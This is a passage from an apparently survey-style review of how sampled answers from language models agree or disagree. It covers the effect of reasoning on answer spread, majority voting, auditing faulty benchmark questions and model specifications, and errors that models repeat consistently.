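The comparison also has to account for accuracy, because the index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong answers, and reasoning leaves fewer of those. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 such problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off, and those 25 may be harder problems with a more tempting mistake. Althoubi repeated the test on problems where both modes produced at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124, so a difference in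 problems can't explain most of the effect.

On the three mathematics benchmarks, where an answer can be any number or expression, the models also gave fewer distinct answers with reasoning on, 0.43 to 0.65 times as many as with it off. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually make fewer different ones. On AIME, for example, reasoning cut the 8B model's unsuccessful samples from about 580 to 200 out of 720, which alone could explain the drop in distinct answers.

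The multiple-choice results avoid that problem because the options are the same in both modes. Each GPQA-Diamond question has three wrong options, so if errors were spread evenly over them, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time. They matched at nearly twice that rate with reasoning off and at more than twice that rate with it on.

The other models fit the pattern less consistently. Althoubi correctly predicted that, for all eight models on MATH-500, the reasoning models would have an index above 0.45 and the others an index below it. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, however, the larger Gemma 3 model, which had no reasoning training, had a higher index than one of the reasoning models.

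With reasoning off, the two Qwen3 models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem on average, compared with about 6,300 with reasoning on. The experiment therefore compares short reasoning with long reasoning, and the gap between a one-word answer and a chain of thought could be larger or smaller.

### Why majority voting hardly suffers

Majority voting improved the reasoning models about as much as the others, after accounting for how little room they had to improve, even though it should work less well when errors coincide. For example, if three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins when the five wrong answers split two, one, one and one, but loses when all five are the same.

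On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single answer raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on. The first gain is three times as large in percentage points, but voting removed just under a third of the errors in each case. Averaged over all the models, it removed a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning.

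Reasoning makes wrong answers agree with each other more often, but it also makes them rarer. How wrong answers are spread affects the vote mainly when fewer than half of the samples are right. Across the ten comparisons, this was true of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. Voting did seem to work less well for reasoning models when some but fewer than half of the samples were right. The correct answer won on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

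One might hope to do better by giving confident answers more weight in the vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this with eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly improved on a plain vote. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. The probability of the answer was a particularly poor guide. In a formula that combined it with five other signals, a higher probability counted towards an 8B answer being correct when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. (At 32B it counted against the answer in both modes.)

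Chain-of-thought reasoning tends to shrink the smaller clusters of sampled answers. This is less of a problem for voting, which needs only the largest cluster to be correct, than for detecting ambiguity, which relies on the smaller clusters.

We can only guess how these results apply to ambiguous questions, because every problem in the experiment had a single accepted answer. The clusters that shrank contained mistakes, not answers to other readings. If long reasoning draws chains towards the answer that seems most plausible, it may also draw them towards the most plausible reading. But a chain, unlike a one-word answer, has room to mention a second reading, and some chains might then adopt it.

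### Does reasoning always raise agreement?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, measured the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, which is 0.3 for ten samples that split six, three and one. The gap was larger when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, and they concluded that reasoning narrows the range of answers. This was a side result in a study of mathematics problems, where better reasoning would bring more samples to the one correct answer anyway.

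*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) concludes that prompting three Gemma 3 models to reason about factual questions mainly made their answers more varied. The paper counted how many questions each model answered correctly in at least a given share of its attempts. Reasoning helped every model answer more questions correctly at least occasionally. In six Gemini and GPT-5 models trained to reason, it also increased the number they answered correctly most of the time. That number fell in the Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to.

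Results on creative writing are mixed too. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), reasoning made Qwen3's stories more alike, but the reasoning version of OLMo 3.1 wrote more varied stories than the ordinary version. Whether reasoning narrows or widens the spread seems to depend on the model's training and the task, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

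Agreement can also become less informative without becoming more common. A model may consider several answers within a long chain and reject all but one, so a disagreement that would have shown up between direct answers may not appear between the final answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They compared agreement with stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives with its answer. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, as an average AUROC over three reasoning models.

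| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science, technology and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two samples can only agree completely or not at all, so the low scores for agreement with two samples are unsurprising. With eight samples, agreement still scored lower than stated confidence, with exceptions such as law questions, where agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence 0.594. Averaging agreement and stated confidence worked better with two samples than either measure alone did with eight, which suggests that each detects errors the other misses.

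Del and colleagues also ran one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, at high and low reasoning effort. For the same number of tokens, agreement predicted errors much less accurately at high effort. Part of the reason may be that long chains leave room for fewer samples.

Stated confidence can miss ambiguity. If a model interprets a question in only one way, it can be rightly confident in its answer to that reading, and the confidence it reports would not reveal the other reading.

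### Comparing models with people who disagree

Another way to study unclear material is to check whether a model's answers divide as the labels of many people do. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 items, each labelled by 100 people. In two of its three parts, people judged whether a statement was true, false or undetermined given a short text. In the third, they chose which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a story. The dataset's creators picked items on which earlier annotators or models had disagreed with the usual label.

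They tested seven reasoning models and recorded each model's scores for the answer options before and after a single chain of thought. They compared each model's answer distribution with that of the 100 people using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Reasoning reduced the distance in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset part. The distance fell even where reasoning made the top answer less accurate, as it did for five of the seven models on the MNLI part.

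They then gave each model the chains written by every other model, which made 49 pairings of reader and writer. From the results, they calculated how much of the variation depended on the answering model and how much on the chain it had read.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy of top answer: share due to the chain | Distance from people: share due to the model | Distance from people: share due to the chain |
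|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| SNLI | 98.6% | 67.7% | 22.2% |
| αNLI | 99.4% | 76.9% | 15.2% |

The chain almost completely determined the top answer. The rest of the distribution depended mostly on which model was answering, although the paper's summary figure of "over 80%" fits only MNLI for this measure. The shares describe only differences between the pairings. They don't mean that reasoning had little effect on the distance, since chains from almost any source reduced it.

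Chen and colleagues also cut the chains short to test how early they determined the answer. On MNLI, the first half of a chain accounted for only 4% of the variation in accuracy, and the first nine-tenths for 65%. The chains usually ended with an explicit conclusion, which determined the answer. Commitment can come early, as in the Georgia example, but a chain may also leave the answer open for most of its length and still make it look certain at the end.

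Chen and colleagues calculated the distributions in this study by dividing each option's raw score by the total, not by sampling answers. A model normally converts its raw scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which magnifies the differences between them. Suppose the scores for three options are 20, 16 and 14. Dividing by the total gives 40%, 32% and 28%, but at a temperature of 1 the model would choose the first option 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis for MNLI with the exponential function, but at a temperature of 10, which flattens the distribution almost as much. Their results show that the scores moved closer to human opinion, but the model's samples might still have been nearly unanimous. Scores taken after one chain also don't show how much the conclusions of separate chains would vary.

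*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used both sampled answers and models' stated estimates of how people would divide. The tasks included judging hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The paper compared models trained to reason, with rewards for answers that a program can check, with ordinary models built on the same base. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. However, in 70% of comparisons, ordinary models came closer when prompted to reason than when answering directly.

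This suggests that reasoning training, rather than the act of reasoning, makes a model neglect minority views. The evidence is indirect because the reasoning-trained models differ from the ordinary ones in more than that training.

On the divisive items, models' stated estimates of the split beat the shares of ten samples in 98% of comparisons. The sampling prompt may have contributed, since it asked for the label people were most likely to choose. A model that follows this instruction should give the majority label every time. But Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found a similar gap on opinion surveys when they asked models simply to pick an answer. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the public's answers, stated distributions averaged 80.1 and the shares of five samples averaged 64.0.

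### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to compare the spread of sampled answers to the same ambiguous questions with reasoning on and off, and the closest studies measure other things.

Saparina and Lapata mention that, in preliminary tests, models trained to reason did no better than ordinary models on ambiguous requests and cost much more to run. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge whether sentences were ambiguous. Prompting them to reason made most of them more balanced between the two labels but less accurate overall. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, reasoning models asked more clarifying questions than older models, and the older models caught up when prompted to reason. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, found that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain from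 unanswerable questions. A model could change in any of these ways without its sampled answers becoming more or less varied.

A direct test would need a model, such as Qwen3, that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. It would also need a third condition that forces a direct answer, for example by allowing only a few tokens, because turning off thinking mode does not guarantee one. All three conditions would have to use the same temperature.

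The questions should come in matched groups. AmbigQA pairs ambiguous questions with clear rewrites for each reading, and the triplets that Goloburda and colleagues built add questions with several correct answers. Before sampling, the researchers should ask the model the clear rewrites to check that it can answer each reading. Otherwise, if a second answer is missing, they can't tell whether the model never adopted that reading or couldn't answer it.

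Ten samples per question would be too few, because it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing a reading that the model uses 5% of the time. At the average chain length in Althoubi's experiment, 59 samples would require about 370,000 tokens per question, although chains for factual questions would probably be shorter.

People or a well-checked classifier should then label which reading of the question each final answer assumes, with a separate category for requests for clarification. They should also record which readings each chain mentions. If most chains mention the second reading and then discard it, the ambiguity is visible in the chains and is lost only in the final answers.

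Reporting only the average spread would be misleading. Suppose that, without reasoning, ambiguous questions have an entropy of 0.7 nats and clear ones have 0.5, mostly because the model makes mistakes. If reasoning lowers these figures to 0.6 and 0.1, ambiguity becomes easier to detect even though both spreads narrow. If it lowers both to 0.1, the spread no longer separates the two kinds of question. The AUROC for separating ambiguous from clear questions would distinguish these outcomes, and either seems possible on current evidence.

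### Choosing how to sample

Until someone runs that experiment, the choice has to rest on what each method does well on other questions. Direct sampling takes little compute and shows which answer a model gives by default. For answers of a word or two, the model's probabilities can replace most of the samples. Direct sampling works badly for calculations and programs, where a wide spread may mean only that the model needed to write out intermediate steps.

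Chain-of-thought sampling removes many of those slips, so any remaining split in the answers is a better reason to examine the question. It takes several times as much compute, and agreement between chains is weak evidence that a question is clear. The chains may contain doubts and alternative readings that the final answers leave out, so it makes sense to search the chains as well as count the answers.

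The answer probabilities after a single chain of thought are useful for studying when the chain reaches its conclusion. They are a poor measure of uncertainty about the answer and a worse measure of uncertainty about the question, because by then the chain usually follows one interpretation of the question.

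## Finding faulty test questions and unclear rules through disagreement

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, sets of questions with a key that usually lists one accepted answer for each. If a question has two reasonable readings and the key covers only one, a model that answers the other reading loses a mark because the question is faulty. A model can also lose a mark for a correct answer if the key is wrong. Benchmarks often contain thousands of questions, too many to check by hand, so auditors use disagreement to decide which to check first.

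Finding faulty test questions is easier than deciding automatically whether to ask a user what they meant, because a person makes the final decision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty and a reviewer has time to check 100. A random selection would contain about 5 of the faulty ones. If ranking the questions by disagreement put 30 faulty ones in the top 100, the reviewer would still check 70 that have no fault, but would find about six times as many faulty questions as with a random selection.

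### Disagreement within a model and between models

Suppose one model always answers "Tbilisi" when asked for the capital of Georgia and another always answers "Atlanta". Comparing models can therefore reveal that a question has a second reading, even when each model's own answers never vary. However, models also differ in what they know, so they often disagree about clear questions because some of them get the answer wrong. They can also disagree when all of them are right, as when they name different things that a fire needs.

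Auditors can also look for answers that contradict the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a word problem that mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but has 2 as its keyed answer. If every model answered 14, there would be no disagreement of either kind, but the mismatch with the key would still expose the fault.

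The benchmark audits below all compare models' answers with the answer key or with each other. They don't test whether repeated samples from one model would find the same faults, so the evidence for using spread this way is mostly indirect.

### From repeated runs to a repaired question

A full audit would combine steps from several studies:

1. Ask each of several models every question several times, with the same prompt and settings, and keep the full answers.
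2. Rank the questions by the spread within each model, the disagreement between models and the number of answers that contradict the key.
3. Have an expert solve the highest-ranked questions before seeing the key, along with a random sample of the rest.
4. Record the cause of the disagreement: several readings, missing or contradictory information, a wrong key, a grading error, or a sound question that is hard.
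5. Add the missing detail, correct the key or fix the grading program. Remove a question only if no repair works, and leave sound questions alone.
6. Run the models again and report the scores before and after the repairs.

Without the random sample in step 3, nobody would know how many faults the ranking had missed.

### How many flagged questions were faulty

Vendrow and colleagues audited samples from 15 older benchmarks, many of which leading models had almost mastered. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions. One problem they removed, from the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K, first mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. The answer is 192 cows if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty.

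| Benchmark | Questions in sample | Faulty question or key | Share of model errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (one-equation word problems) | 109 | 9 | 93% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 5% |

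Most of the apparent model failures on the first three benchmarks were due to faults in the test, while nearly all those on the last two were real. The number of faults found is a minimum, because the audit skips any faulty question on which every model gave the listed answer.

Faulty questions can also change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original GSM8K and second on the revised version.

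Truong and colleagues used a method described below to rank the questions in nine benchmarks by how suspicious they were, and experts reviewed the top 50 in each. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. These faults included grading errors, which make a model look unreliable even when the question is clear. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault, but roughly 28 of those were grading errors. In one case, the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

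Other audits had more false alarms. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of labelling errors, had experts check labels that models disagreed with. In MNBM, a dataset of labelled summaries, the models disagreed with 39% of the labels, but the experts' checks implied that only about 17% of the labels were wrong. Even if the models disagreed with every wrong label, the original label was right in more than half of the disagreements.

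*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) is the clearest counterexample, because a model's failure on a question was almost useless as a sign that the question was faulty. AI models wrote questions on machine learning and finance from textbooks and checked each solution repeatedly. Experts then reviewed 88 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong and found 2 with a wrong answer key (2.3%), compared with 3 in a random sample of 202 (1.5%). At about 24 minutes per question, reviewing the 88 failures would take some 35 hours. The same two models had also written and checked the questions, so they may have already removed the faults they could detect.

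A filter thus works much better on a carelessly made benchmark, where many of the questions that models disagree on are faulty, than on a clean one, where almost all of them are just hard.

### Telling a faulty question from a hard one

Truong and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at which models failed. They used results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark and assumed that each benchmark measures a single ability. Under their assumptions, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

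$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-z_j)}}$$

where *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the question's difficulty. The chance rises with ability on every question, so models that do well overall should also do better on each question. An invented example with six models shows how a question can violate this pattern.

| Overall score of the model | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | Correlation with score |
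|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.88 |
| Suspicious question | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | −0.88 |

Both questions split the models three to three, so measures of disagreement can't tell them apart. The second is suspicious because the better models fail it. Something similar happened with a safety question in Australian slang that used "bird" to mean a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher.

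On GSM8K, these correlations revealed known faults much faster than the variance of the models' results or Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. They also led an expert to 16 faults that the earlier audit had missed. The method can wrongly flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill, because such a question can also correlate negatively with the rest. It also needs a varied group of models, since closely related ones tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

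### Why reviewers should not simply delete divisive questions

Skipping the review and deleting every question on which models disagree would remove hard questions along with faulty ones and favour the models used for the filtering, although it would save a lot of work.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound questions, and models A and B each answer 80 correctly, with independent errors. Both are right on 64 questions, only A is right on 16, only B is right on another 16, and both give the same wrong answer to the last 4. Deleting the 32 questions on which they disagree leaves 68. Each model answers 64 of those correctly, so its score rises from 80% to 94%. Model C, which also answers 80% of the full benchmark correctly but makes unrelated errors, would still score about 80%. A and B would then appear far more accurate than C, although all three did equally well on the full benchmark.

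With real questions, C's score would usually rise somewhat too, because models tend to find the same questions difficult and the remaining ones would be easier. The test would then be worse at distinguishing between strong models. Human review avoids most of this problem by keeping the sound questions, but it can still favor A and B if reviewers check only the questions those two failed. They will then excuse some of A's and B's errors but still count equally excusable errors by C.

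### Answers that flip when the context changes

Instability doesn't reliably identify faulty questions either. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions and compared eight models' answers with and without them, sampling 20 answers per question in each condition. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on some questions changed a lot. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell by 2.1 percentage points on average but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, after a correction for chance.

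To see whether ill-formed questions were responsible, they had three models judge whether each of 1,690 questions was ambiguous or underspecified.

| Models that flagged the question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 57.9% | 25.2% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The number of flags had almost no correlation with how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed, or in which direction. The model's uncertainty without the extra text was more informative. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured it as *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of correct samples, so it is highest when half the samples are correct. Its correlation with the size of the change was 0.21. (The figure was 0.66 when they calculated both quantities from the same samples, because the same random noise affected both.)

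On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' flips was 0.00. If faulty wording caused the flips, different models should flip on the same questions. Flips seem instead to show where a particular model is unsure, which is a poor reason to send a question for repair.

The flags were an imperfect standard, since all three models flagged only about one in eight of the questions that any of them did. People without specialist knowledge of each subject would have struggled to do better. Still, an auditor who sees answers change between two runs should check whether several models have trouble with the question before suspecting its wording.

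### Judging the question without sampling answers

A model can also read a question and judge whether it is clear. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. The question in the title comes from a real benchmark and leaves open which championship and time period it refers to and what "richest" means. The classifier doesn't use spread, so the results suggest how common unclear questions are but don't show whether spread would find them.

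The classifier marked 15.9% of a sample from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA as underspecified, and 53.4% of FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts. These percentages are rough, because the classifier's accuracy was 71% on questions with existing labels and 77% on a smaller set checked by an expert. It also flagged at least one question that seems hard rather than unclear. The question was about the vaccine for the disease that killed a composer's father, and the classifier flagged it because historians dispute the cause of death.

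Huang and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the flagged questions to make them specific without changing the listed answers. Each model answered the questions that the other had rewritten. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of an answer match the listed answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
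|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons, which suggests that unclear wording accounts for some of the apparent failures. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the gain is an upper limit on the effect of unclear wording, because the rewriting models could see the correct answers and may have added hints. The rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, which rules out the most obvious hints, but a question can reveal a lot about its answer without using any of the same words. Applying the same rewriting to the questions that the classifier judged clear would show how much of the gain came from hints.

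Keeping the answer key fixed when rewriting a question can also hide a fault. One TriviaQA question wrongly treats Mendelssohn's "The Wedding March" and Wagner's "Here Comes the Bride" as the same piece of music. The key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini lost the mark for answering Wagner. A rewrite could fix this question by dropping the second title. But a HotpotQA question asks for the code name of a landing barge, and its listed answer is "Operation Neptune", the name of the Normandy landings. The key itself looks wrong, so rewriting the question to fit it would hide the mistake.

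### Clear and contested moral choices

People disagree about some questions even when everyone understands them. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied how models answer such questions in an early paper, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 scenarios with an obvious choice, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither choice was clearly better, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. They call the second group ambiguous, although the wording is usually clear and the difficulty is in choosing.

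Each scenario came in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two orders for the options. The models answered each form five times for the clear scenarios and ten times for the contested ones, at a temperature of 1. Scherrer and colleagues used the answers to separate uncertainty within each form from differences between forms, much as clarification ensembling does with readings of a question. For instance, a model that always picks the first option will choose each action half the time across the two orders, so it looks undecided only because the order changes.

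Most models were confident about the clear scenarios and uncertain about the contested ones, which supports using spread to find contested questions. But spread was misleading for some models. Six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain about the clear scenarios, three of them mainly because their answers changed with the form of the question. Seven models, including GPT-4, had clear preferences on the contested scenarios, with an average split of about 80 to 20.

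Comparing models would not have fixed the second problem. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely on the contested scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.75. For example, all four strongly preferred refusing to help the dying parent. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), a later study that reused the scenarios, also found that models were more uncertain on the contested ones and less consistent across different forms of the same question.

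### Testing the rules that models follow

AI companies write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. When two rules conflict or a rule is vague, models trained on the same document may behave differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used such differences to look for problems in the rules.

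The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve costs. This pits doing the task as asked against the interests of the business. Other versions of each request leaned towards one of the two values. Filtering left more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected about 300,000 varied ones.

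Twelve models from four companies responded to the scenarios. Another model scored every response on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models. If half the responses score 5 on a value and half score 2, the standard deviation for that value is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, which is too many for a useful filter. Most of the models were divided in more than 70,000 scenarios.

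The researchers tested whether disagreement pointed to faulty rules by checking responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different companies acted as judges, and a response failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
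|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative. If the rules are consistent and models respond in very different ways, at least one response should usually be acceptable, so when all of them fail, the rules may leave no acceptable option. For example, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues describe requests for risky information that may have a research use, where helping conflicts with safety rules and refusing conflicts with a rule to "assume best intentions".

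All five models failed together 4.6 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed as in random ones, but this still happened in only about one in twenty of the scenarios with disagreement. In most of the rest, some models passed and others failed, which could mean that some models broke a clear rule. For example, when a user asked which presidential candidate to vote for, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. That looks like a fault in the models, and rewriting a rule on political neutrality might not help.

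In 17.9% of the high-disagreement scenarios, all five models passed. In one, a user wanted to build self-defence tools. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The paper treats such cases as evidence that the specification lacks detail. They could equally be false alarms, since a good rule may deliberately allow several responses. If unanimous failure shows a contradiction and unanimous success shows a lack of detail, almost any result can be taken as evidence of a flaw in the specification.

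The failure rates also depend on how one combines the judges' verdicts. In the group with the most disagreement among OpenAI models, all five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three judges was 0.42, which is only moderate agreement.

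Some of the judges' disagreements pointed to unclear rules. One response outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 judged it compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omission. An added sentence in the specification could settle whether leaving out well-established facts breaks the rule on accuracy. As with benchmark questions, a person still has to read the case and decide whether the rule needs changing.

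## Agreement on wrong answers

Ten samples from a language model can all give the same wrong answer because, although each is drawn separately, they share the same weights, training data and prompt, and a fault in any of these can affect them all. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten witnesses on the colour of a car, which is convincing partly because the witnesses stood in different places and would have made different mistakes.

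### Random error and shared error

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model gives the right answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The table shows how often the most common answer is right.

| Samples | Right answer has probability 60% | Right answer has probability 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The first model's mistakes are random error, which averaging removes. The second model has shared error, meaning its samples tend towards the same wrong answer, and drawing more of them only makes that tendency clearer. Althoubi cites a study by Bahuguna in which majority voting was less accurate than a single sample on 57% of GPQA-Diamond questions for one small model and 66% for another.

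Unanimous agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is right, because all the samples can share the same error. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always answers 70 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer to the other 20. With two samples per question, the samples will agree on about 90 questions, and 75 of those answers (83%) will be right. With ten samples, agreement on the 20 uncertain questions becomes very rare, and the share of right answers rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. More samples won't raise it further, because the model answers the 10 questions it gets wrong as consistently as the 70 it gets right.

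### Errors repeated in all fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors. They apply the term when the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 have the same meaning as that answer.

Two test sets each contain correct answers and only one kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's errors on SciQ, a set of science questions.

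| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Classifier trained on internal representations | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| The same, plus a second model's representations | 0.866 | 0.941 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since samples that all agree have almost no entropy, whether they are right or wrong. The next three rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors.

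Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling can't reveal. The largest models tested had about 70 billion parameters and date from 2024.

For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer, and a classifier used the internal representations of both. With Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the larger second models' representations alone worked nearly as well as the combination. Llama-3.1-70B's, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.879 for the combination. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a better model rather than from combining two.

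### Confident errors on hard science questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They drew 50 samples for each question in GPQA-Diamond and the AIME mathematics problems, at a temperature of 1. Ding compared agreement, the share of samples giving the most common answer, with whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking.

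The table shows results for GPQA-Diamond. The first two rows cover the same questions as each other, and so do the last two.

| Model and prompt | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no request for reasoning | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 59% | 28% |

GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all its results, and the error rate was only four percentage points lower when agreement was high. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since these figures imply an error rate of about 65% when it was below 80%. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, even though people wrote their own prompts.

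Ding acknowledges several limits of this data. Nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates, and the participants may have shared code. The main study covers one family of models and two benchmarks, with no models trained to reason, and some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed. Ding repeated part of the experiment on 48 questions, this time recording the model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (89% against 82% on average), and both models were 48% accurate.

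A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, shows a similar pattern. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), it produced 594 sets of five answers to GPQA-Diamond questions. All five answers matched in 520 sets, but the first answer was right in only 283 of the 594, so at least 237 of the unanimous sets (46%) were wrong.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to test what causes this agreement. For each question, they estimated from other runs how often GPT-4.1 models gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. In their own experiment on five open models with a fixed procedure, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. Samples can therefore be independent and still agree on a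 mistake, because the model has a stable tendency to give one wrong answer. The study doesn't establish what causes that tendency.

### Adding other models

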